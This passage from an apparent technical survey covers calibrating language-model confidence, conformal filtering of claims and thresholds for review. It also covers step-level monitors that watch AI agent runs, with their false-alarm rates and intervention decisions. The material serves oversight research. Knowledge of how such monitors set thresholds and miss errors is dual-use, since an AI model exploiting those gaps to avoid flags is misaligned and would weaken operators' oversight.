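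One solution is to calibrate each score separately on the same labels. Suppose answers with a token probability near 0.60 are right 55% of the time, and those with a stated confidence near 0.95 are right 70% of the time. The calibrated scores are then 0.55 and 0.70. Both estimate the probability that the answer is correct, but each uses only one signal. Estimating the probability given both signals requires labelled cases with both scores. A plain average of several calibrated scores can also help, as the next section describes.

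Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, combine token and stated confidence for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They convert both to log-odds and add three more inputs: how closely the two agree, the gap between the two most likely options, and the negative entropy over all the options. A logistic regression combines them:

probability = σ(b + w₁ × input₁ + … + w₅ × input₅), with no weight below 0

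If we use only the first two inputs, with weights of 1 and 0.3 and b = −0.5, a token probability of 0.60 and a stated confidence of 0.95 give σ(0.41 + 0.88 − 0.50) = 0.69. Dang and colleagues report that the full method had a lower calibration error than either kind of confidence alone.

The weights are kept at zero or above so that stronger evidence never lowers the result, but the agreement input undermines this. If the token probability is 0.30 and the stated confidence rises from 0.30 to 0.90, the agreement falls, and the final probability can fall with it. Two matching low scores also count as full agreement, though they give little reason to think the answer is correct.

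A last step shifts b until the average probability equals the observed accuracy. If two answers have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 but only half of such answers are right, subtracting 1.30 from both log-odds lowers the probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29, which keeps their order and brings the average to 0.50. This quickly corrects the probabilities when accuracy differs on a new task, provided the developer has enough labels from that task to estimate its accuracy.

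### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately in the first place, and stated confidence works through any interface.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a version of the Brier score. After answering, the model states a confidence from 0 to 100. If q_i is its probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

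loss = Σ q_i × (y − i/100)²

Suppose answers of some kind are right 70% of the time. A model that always states 70% confidence in them has an average loss of 0.21, while one that always states 50% or always states 90% has an average loss of 0.25. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. The training data need only right-or-wrong labels, not a target confidence for each answer.

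Three models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on that dataset and four others. The average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's calibration on GSM8K hardly changed.

Xi and colleagues take the confidence from the model's hidden states instead. They train a linear probe to predict, just before the model writes its answer, whether that answer will be correct. The model then writes 20 responses to each training question, and the probe scores them. Software replaces every confidence number in a response, including those in the reasoning, with the probe's score. A second model checks that the wording still fits, so that "definitely true" doesn't appear next to a confidence of 35. They then fine-tune the base version of the model on the edited responses, and the finished model no longer needs the probe.

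| Confidence stated by Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, three other datasets | AUROC, three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Trained on the share of samples that were correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on each question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

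ConfTuner ranked answers better on the new datasets, while training on probe scores gave better calibration. ConfTuner adjusts only the final confidence number, so the reasoning can contradict it. When a ConfTuner response also stated a confidence in its reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points 28% of the time, compared with 0.1% after training on probe scores.

Probe scores were better training targets than the share of correct samples, which is surprising because that share was the more accurate estimate of how often the model was right. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to express what its hidden states already encode, but can only memorise what they don't encode. Most of the probe scores' advantage came from questions the model almost never got right.

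The stated confidence was well calibrated across questions, but it wasn't a good way to choose among answers to the same question. The model trained on probe scores gave these results on TriviaQA with 16 samples per question.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 78.59% |
| Most confident sample | 77.75% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 79.05% |
| Correct if any of the 16 samples is correct | 87.19% |

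The weighted vote was clearly better than the most confident sample, but its lead of about half a point over the majority vote could be chance. The original probe's AUROC on TriviaQA explains this result, since it was 0.948 over all samples but 0.743 among samples for the same question. The probe also missed consistent errors. When the model gave the same wrong answer under every ordering of the options in a multiple-choice test, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67.

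### Confidence for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, extend this kind of training to single claims. Their model lists its claims with a confidence for each before it writes the response. They call the method CURE, and it has three stages:

- The model learns the format and how to write relevant claims that someone could check.
- It sees pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences, and learns to prefer the version that fits the evidence better.
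- It gets rewards for true claims, but the rewards don't affect the tokens that express confidence.

Liu and Wang separate the last two stages because training the model for truth and calibration at the same time failed. As the model improved, most of its claims became true, so it could easily earn reward by giving them all high confidence. About 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9.

With Llama-3.1-8B, CURE raised the share of true claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Confidence scores improved on FactBench, another set of long-form prompts, where AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 and ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136, but they worsened on biographies, where AUROC fell slightly and ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189.

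The second stage, which Liu and Wang call calibration optimization, mainly improved the ranking. On FactBench, it raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648 but barely changed ECE, which went from 0.157 to 0.159. This may be because the targets separate good claims from bad ones but aren't measured frequencies. A language model produced them by revising the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.

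The system drops low-confidence claims at the end, as in uncertainty-aware decoding. To set a cut-off that corresponds to a particular error rate, a developer would still need to fit a map from scores to probabilities using labelled claims.

### Hedging words

Models also express doubt in phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that". People may read these differently from how a model uses them, but the phrases could still be informative if the model used each one consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets.

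Researchers measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of other sampled responses that didn't contradict it, then averaged this over all sentences that used a given phrase. If "I think" averages 0.75 on one set of questions, the test is whether new sentences with "I think" also have an internal confidence near 0.75.

Within a dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages for different phrases were also close together, so even a correct conversion table would give similar numbers for most phrases.

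The order of the phrases looked more stable in large part because sentences with no hedge were counted as their own category. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with that category and 0.27 without it. A developer could therefore treat a hedge as a rough warning, but shouldn't convert "probably" into 0.8. Internal confidence here means agreement among samples, so it too misses errors repeated across samples.

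### Showing uncertainty to people

A well-calibrated number helps a reader only if it leads to better decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of responses that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

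The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The output group saw a single score for the whole response, and the token group saw the less probable words highlighted in red. The relation group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

| | No uncertainty | Output | Relation | Token |
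|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No clear change | 31.8% | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No clear change | 24.7% | No clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Highlighting tokens made people agree with the AI more often, possibly because most words in a fluent response are highly probable, so a page with few highlights looks reassuring. There was no clear sign that this effect depended on whether the AI was right. The diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers but also led them to check fewer outside sources. None of the displays significantly changed how often people answered correctly.

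The experiment can't isolate the effect of level of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and in the source of their scores. The token group saw values based on word probabilities, while the other two groups saw versions of the model's stated confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues also kept cases where the model was confident and wrong, to match what users see in practice. Scores calibrated on similar medical questions might have helped people more.

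## Setting thresholds and keeping them valid

When software acts on a score without a person reading it, someone has to choose the threshold at which it acts. In 1970, Chow derived the standard rule for setting this threshold in a classifier that may decline to answer. The rule also applies to any output that a system can either accept or send for review.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an output is correct. Accepting the output costs nothing if it is right and E if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. Sending it to a reviewer costs R in either case. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

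(1 − p) × E < R, which means p > 1 − R/E

If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, the system should accept an output without review when its probability of being correct is above 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Accepting an output at 0.97 has an expected cost of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the cost of a review, while accepting one at 0.90 has an expected cost of 2, which is more. The threshold depends only on the two costs, so a better model needs fewer reviews but keeps the same threshold.

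This version assumes that the reviewer corrects every error. If the reviewer corrects only a share s, the threshold becomes 1 − R/(s × E), or about 0.94 when s is 0.8. Reviewers may also struggle with the same cases as the model. Lin and colleagues describe a more general rule, learning to defer, which compares the model's expected loss with the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on some kind of question and the reviewer 82%. A review then saves 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and costs 1, so it is not worthwhile, even though 0.80 is far below the 0.95 threshold.

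The rule also needs a calibrated probability for whatever the system is deciding on. If a faulty paragraph has a loss of 15 and a review has a loss of 1, the threshold is 0.93. In the earlier example of 200 paragraphs, the claim probability of 0.95 is above the threshold but the paragraph probability of 0.70 isn't, and printing everything would give an average loss of 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 per paragraph.

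Finally, the rule covers a single decision. It assumes that accepting one output doesn't change the choices that come later, and that reviewers always have time for one more case.

### Choosing a cut-off to meet a target

Many operators can't quantify the harm an error does, but they know how many cases their reviewers can handle or how many errors they can tolerate. They can use labelled data to choose a cut-off that stays within that limit. The table uses the 200 labelled claims from the binning example, 49 of which were false.

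| Flag claims scoring below | Claims flagged | False claims caught | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 12% | 22.6% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 29% | 20.6% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 49% | 16.7% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80% | 10.0% |

A team that can review 50 claims would choose a cut-off of 0.8, while a team that wants to catch at least three-quarters of the false claims (a recall of 0.75) would choose 0.9. Neither team needs calibrated probabilities, because both can use the labels to measure the effect of each cut-off.

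*Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that helps customer-support agents at the bank Capital One. A small network scores each response from the language model's hidden states, and the system hides responses with low scores. It reached a precision of 0.95 while showing 70.1% of responses. Huang and colleagues assume that the system has retrieved the right documents, so the score doesn't cover retrieval errors.

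A precision of 0.95 is an average over the responses shown, whereas the cost rule applies to each response separately. Suppose half of the responses shown are right 99% of the time and the other half 91% of the time. Precision is 0.95, but with costs of 1 and 20, the less accurate half should go to a reviewer.

### One cut-off applied to many steps

Suppose a monitor checks every step of an agent's run and raises a false alarm on 1% of good steps. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a good run of 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. This is the formula for a constant hazard, with false alarms in place of errors.

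| False alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Above 99% |

To keep the rate for a 50-step run at 5%, the operator needs a per-step rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.1%. A per-step rate of 0.1% keeps the run's rate within 5% even if the alarms depend on each other, because the chance of any alarm can't exceed the sum of the per-step chances, 50 × 0.1% = 5%. At 1% per step, the rate for the run could be anywhere from 1%, if all the alarms fall in the same runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one.

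Another option is to keep the 1% cut-off but require several alarms. The next table compares the two rules on a good run and on two kinds of failing run, each with 50 independent steps. In one failing run, a single bad step has an 80% chance of setting off an alarm. In the other, the agent is slightly off course throughout, and every step has a 10% chance.

| Rule | Good run flagged | One bad step, run flagged | Slightly off course, run flagged |
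|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 39% | 88% | 99% |
| At least three alarms | 1.4% | 7% | 89% |

Counting alarms works well for gradual problems but misses nearly all runs with a single serious mistake, such as an email to the wrong person. An operator could use a count for routine steps and a separate, stricter check before any action the agent can't undo.

The operator can also set the cut-off from whole runs, for example by recording the lowest step score in each of 200 successful past runs and choosing a cut-off that 10 of those scores fall below. A new successful run then has about a 5% chance of an alarm, regardless of how its steps depend on each other, because the operator counted runs instead of steps. The system can still raise the alarm as soon as one step scores below the cut-off. DeepConf's rule for abandoning weak traces also acts on the lowest score so far, but it sets a separate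 cut-off for each question.

### Moving a cut-off to new data

A cut-off chosen on past cases can fail when the new cases are different. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested this with 19 uncertainty methods on Llama-3-8B and, for the 16 that don't need a model's internal states, on GPT-4o mini. They used 500 calibration questions to find the threshold that should catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share it actually caught on 1,000 test questions. They repeated this for targets from 0 to 1 and averaged the gaps:

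average recall error = average of |target recall − actual recall|

An error of 0.10 means recall missed its target by 10 percentage points on average. Thresholds that flagged every answer, whatever the target, would have an error of 0.5. The table shows some results for Llama-3-8B answering TriviaQA questions.

| Method | Threshold set on TriviaQA | On Natural Questions | On GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
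| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average log probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| INSIDE (hidden states of several samples) | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |

When the calibration and test questions both came from TriviaQA, 17 of the 19 methods had an error below 0.05 with Llama. With GPT-4o mini, only one of the 16 methods did, and most had errors between 0.05 and 0.08. Thresholds set on another dataset of factual questions usually did somewhat worse with Llama, and those set on school mathematics often did much worse. A method that does well on one dataset may therefore need a new threshold for another.

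The largest error, 0.395, came from the opposite transfer, when LARS with GPT-4o mini used a threshold set on TriviaQA for test questions from GSM8K. LARS's training data included both datasets, so training on several tasks doesn't ensure that one threshold will suit all of them.

Bakman and colleagues state that only MARS, semantic entropy and Eccentricity, which measures how far apart the sampled answers are, had consistently low errors. In their tables, a version of Eccentricity that scores each answer separately also stayed below 0.10 throughout, with a highest error of 0.098.

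Adding typing errors or earlier conversation to the prompt had little effect on how well most methods ranked answers, but adding an instruction to answer confidently made many methods rank them less well. An operator who edits the system prompt should therefore recheck the threshold on labelled cases.

Combining methods can improve the ranking. Bakman and colleagues used 100 labelled cases to put the scores on a common scale, then combined all the available methods. The figures are prediction rejection ratios, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance.

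| Combination | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Average of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Average of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Average after isotonic regression | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Linear model after isotonic regression | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

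Plain averaging of normalised scores helped GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA but did worse than the best single method on GSM8K. A linear model that learned a weight for each calibrated score matched or beat the best single method in all four cases. These results are about ranking, so they don't show whether a threshold on a combined score transfers better to new data.

### Filtering claims with a guarantee

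A threshold that just meets a target on the calibration set may miss it on new cases, even if the data distribution hasn't changed. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for choosing a threshold from a limited number of labelled cases, corrects for this and comes with a proof of how often the result will be right. The proof holds for any score, even a poor one.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use conformal prediction to remove doubtful claims from a response so that all remaining claims are correct with a chosen probability, 1 − α. Suppose an editor wants at least 80% of filtered paragraphs to be free of errors, so α is 0.2. The editor has nine past paragraphs in which every claim has been scored and checked.

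1. For each paragraph, find the highest score of any false claim. Removing every claim up to that score leaves only true ones. If the paragraph has no false claims, record 0.
2. Sort the nine values. Here they are 0, 0, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.91.
3. Take the value in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With n = 9 this is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.74.
4. In each new paragraph, remove every claim that scores 0.74 or less.

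If a new paragraph has claims scored 0.95, 0.88, 0.80, 0.71 and 0.60, the system keeps the first three. The guarantee comes from ranking the unknown score of the new paragraph's highest-scoring false claim among the corresponding scores from the other nine paragraphs. If the new paragraph comes from the same source as those nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than 0.74, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

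When no two values are tied, the probability also can't exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 0.9 here, so the method isn't much stricter than necessary. For a 95% guarantee, the editor would need at least 19 paragraphs, because with only nine the formula requires a tenth value that doesn't exist.

With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct biographies from 30% to 80%, and of fully correct solutions to competition mathematics problems from 75% to 95%. They report that the method kept most claims. How many it keeps depends on the quality of the scores. Because an empty response counts as correct, the method would still meet its guarantee with useless scores, but only by deleting nearly everything.

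Deleting claims suits some kinds of output better than others. Deleting the only claim in a short answer would leave nothing, so *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes the claim less specific instead, for example by changing "It opened in 1890" to "It opened in the late nineteenth century". In a chain of reasoning, removing one step can leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as correct. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling from the responses whose claims have high enough scores. It reports more useful output than deletion at the same target, especially when claims depend on each other.

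### Controlling an average loss

The filter treats a paragraph with one false claim as no better than one with ten. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses that can take intermediate values, such as the share of a paragraph's false claims that the system fails to flag. As the threshold λ rises, the system flags more claims and this loss can only fall. If the loss is never more than B, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

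(n / (n + 1)) × average loss at λ + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 labelled paragraphs, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 10%, this becomes 0.99 × average loss + 0.01 ≤ 0.10, so the average loss on the labelled paragraphs must be at most 9.1%. The margin below 10% allows for the possibility that the new paragraph has the maximum loss.

The proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises, and the error rate among the remaining claims doesn't have this property. Suppose a paragraph has a false claim scored 0.9 and true claims scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. As the threshold rises and the filter removes the lowest-scored claims, the error rate goes from 1/4 to 1/3, 1/2 and 1, then drops to 0 when no claims are left. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses like this, the real average loss can exceed the target by almost any amount.

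One remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. In the example, this worst loss stays at 1 until the false claim is gone, so the method becomes very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with smoothing the average loss, which is less strict but omits the correction for a small calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that adding one more case barely changes the chosen threshold, so a loss that sometimes rises can still qualify.

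### What a conformal guarantee covers

These guarantees are averages over new cases and over possible calibration sets. They don't give the probability that a particular paragraph is correct. For example, a filter could leave every paragraph about famous people free of errors, but only half of those about obscure people. If famous people make up 80% of requests, 90% of all paragraphs are still free of errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that Cherian and colleagues have extended claim filtering to give guarantees for subgroups of prompts.

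The averages also require exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally likely in any order. A new model version, a new kind of user, or dependence between an agent's steps can break this. Each step builds on the ones before it, so step 40 of a run that is going badly doesn't resemble a random step from past runs. Even if every step has a 5% error rate, adding the rates over ten steps shows only that the chance of an error somewhere in the run is at most 50%, which is too loose to be useful.

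Treating each run as one case avoids the problem of non-exchangeable steps, since whole runs on similar tasks can still be exchangeable. But once the monitor starts stopping flagged runs, the operator no longer learns how those runs would have ended, and new labels come only from the runs it didn't stop. Letting a random sample of flagged runs finish in a test environment would supply some of the missing labels.

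### Tests that stay valid during a run

An operator who watches a run checks the evidence again after every step, without knowing how many steps there will be. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, treat this as a sequential hypothesis test. A verifier, such as a process reward model, scores each step. Their method then asks how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one:

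M = probability of these scores in failing runs / probability in successful runs

Suppose low scores occur at 40% of steps in failing runs and 10% of steps in successful ones, independently from step to step. A low score multiplies M by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a high score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. If M starts at 1 and the scores are low, low, high and low, its successive values are 4, 16, 10.7 and 42.7.

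In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1, so M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Similarly, an alarm that sounds when M reaches 1/α has at most an α chance of ever sounding in a successful run, however long the run lasts. With α = 0.05, the alarm in the example sounds at the fourth step.

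In practice the operator must estimate the two probabilities, so Ville's inequality no longer holds exactly. Sadhuka and colleagues use part of the labelled runs to estimate M and the rest to set the threshold. They record the highest M in each successful run and choose a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate below α for all but a share δ of possible calibration sets. With 100 successful runs, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, they would let only 4 runs exceed the threshold, even though α alone would allow 10. With α and δ both at 0.05, the method never raises an alarm if it has fewer than 59 successful runs.

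These are their results on HotpotQA with a false alarm limit of 40%, which is looser than most operators would accept.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag when the verifier's score drops below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated M with a version of Ville's rule | 41% | 84% |
| Calibrated threshold on the verifier's score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

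Calibrating the verifier's score with isotonic regression didn't control false alarms either. A calibrated score of 0.3 means that 30% of runs with that score succeed. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that get flagged, which also depends on how many runs get each score. Suppose 100 runs score 0.3 and 100 score 0.9. A cut-off of 0.4 flags 30 of the 120 successful runs, or 25%. If 300 runs score 0.3 instead, it flags 90 of 180, or 50%, even though the calibration is the same.

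Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found that a simpler method was competitive. They used the same threshold at every step and set it with conformal risk control or a stricter high-probability version, counting false alarms over whole solutions. On mathematics problems with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, the high-probability version caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator did with its calibrated threshold. The version of E-valuator that uses Ville's inequality exceeded its false alarm limits of 5% and 10% for Mistral-7B.

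Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator stopped failing runs earlier than a single threshold did, but Schirmer and colleagues found that the single threshold was faster, raising alarms about halfway through the run. The two teams used different verifiers. Schirmer and colleagues also averaged the delay only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches mainly obvious failures can look faster.

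The quality of the step score mattered more than the choice of test. With false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors for Mistral caught more than 90% of wrong solutions when a process reward model scored the steps, and about 50% when the score was the lowest token log probability in each step. Random alarms at that rate would catch about 30%.

Some tests allow for changes during the run. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) restarts its test when the trend in the model's entropy changes, and divides the permitted error δ among the resulting parts of the run. The j-th part gets 6δ/(π²j²). With δ = 0.05, the first three parts get 0.030, 0.008 and 0.003, and the total never exceeds 0.05 however many restarts there are.

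Operators face the same problem of repeated checking when they monitor a deployed system for drift over weeks. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested ways to detect changes in the automatic judge that grades a system's output. Repeating an ordinary significance test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of streams in which nothing had changed. A test built on the same principle as Ville's inequality kept the false-alarm rate at 3%.

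### When an alarm should lead to action

A monitor can estimate the risk of failure perfectly and still lead to bad decisions, because the operator needs to know whether intervening would help. The intervention advantage, introduced in the first section, measures how much it would help.

Suppose that asking a person carries a loss of 2 and always prevents an error that hasn't happened yet. In the bridge task, correcting a wrongly opened page carries a loss of 1, and sending a wrong email carries a loss of 50.

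| Situation | Chance of error | Expected cost of continuing | Expected cost of asking | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to open a page | 20% | 0.2 | 2 | −1.8 |
| About to send the email | 20% | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Email sent, no correction possible | 90% | 45 | 47 | −2 |

The page and the email need opposite decisions even though both carry a 20% risk. The last situation has by far the highest risk, but asking is pointless there because nobody can undo the mistake. Lin and colleagues note that Chow's rule is the special case where the only alternative to continuing has a fixed payoff. The advantage of that alternative then always rises with the risk, so a threshold on risk is enough.

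In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They returned to the same point in a run and tried three actions from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. No threshold on risk alone could reliably separate these two groups. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

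Zhang and colleagues found that a controller chose better actions when it learned to predict the utility of intervening instead of the chance of failure. With the same inputs and type of model, this change reduced regret, the average utility lost compared with the best action in hindsight, from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when asked, a controller trained on the outcomes of all three actions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. Routing by predicted failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, and collecting the training data requires an environment that the developer can replay.

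An intervention can also disrupt a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic model that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The table shows the best of four versions for each agent.

| Agent and tasks | Success without the critic | Success with the critic |
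|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, HotpotQA | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotpotQA | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, ALFWorld | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and the critic helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the critic would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. Qwen failed 89% of the time, which predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. An agent with the same r and d that failed 43% of the time would lose about 27 points.

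Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before deploying a critic. The estimate of d in their ALFWorld pilot came from very few runs, because only about 11% succeeded without the critic. A pilot of that size can detect a loss as large as MiniMax's, but it can't reliably confirm a gain of two or three points.
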